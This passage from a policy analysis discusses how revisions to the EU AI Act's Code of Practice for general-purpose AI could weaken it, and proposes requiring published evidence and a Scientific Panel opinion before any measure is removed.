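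The disagreement is therefore largely about whether companies base their positions on the evidence. The history of the disinformation code supports both sides. Signatories accepted many more commitments in 2022 than in 2018, after reports had shown what the first version lacked. In 2025 the platforms accepted fewer, and Democracy Reporting International could not find a convincing reason for this in what they wrote.

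### Whether a revision could weaken the Code

Any procedure that lets the AI Office strengthen the Code also lets it remove requirements. Under the disinformation code, each platform could withdraw from the measures it disliked, so platforms didn't have to change the text. AI developers can't withdraw from individual measures, so a company that objects to one has more reason to press for it to be removed for everyone.

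Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) warned that the draft Code threatened to undermine the AI Act. A company could use this kind of legal argument in a review to have a measure deleted. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, found that ambiguities in the Act give the AI Office substantial discretion. The Office could use that discretion to make the Code more lenient as well as stricter.

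The Commission could find a revised Code adequate only if it still covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. But the present text goes well beyond those duties. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators' freedom to publish, six-monthly updates or an executive responsible for risk, so the Commission could probably remove all three and still find the Code adequate.

Leaving the Code unchanged also has risks, because the gaps that the incidents of 2026 exposed would remain along with the parts that work.

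The AI Office could reduce the danger by making it harder to remove a measure than to improve one. For each deletion, it could publish the evidence from companies' reports that the measure had not worked and, before deciding, ask the Scientific Panel to publish an opinion. When EU legislators revised the rules on environmental impact assessment, they took a similar step by requiring authorities to give reasons for their decisions and respond to the public's concerns. The Commission could still weaken the Code under such a procedure, but companies and critics would know which requirement it had dropped and could check its reasons.
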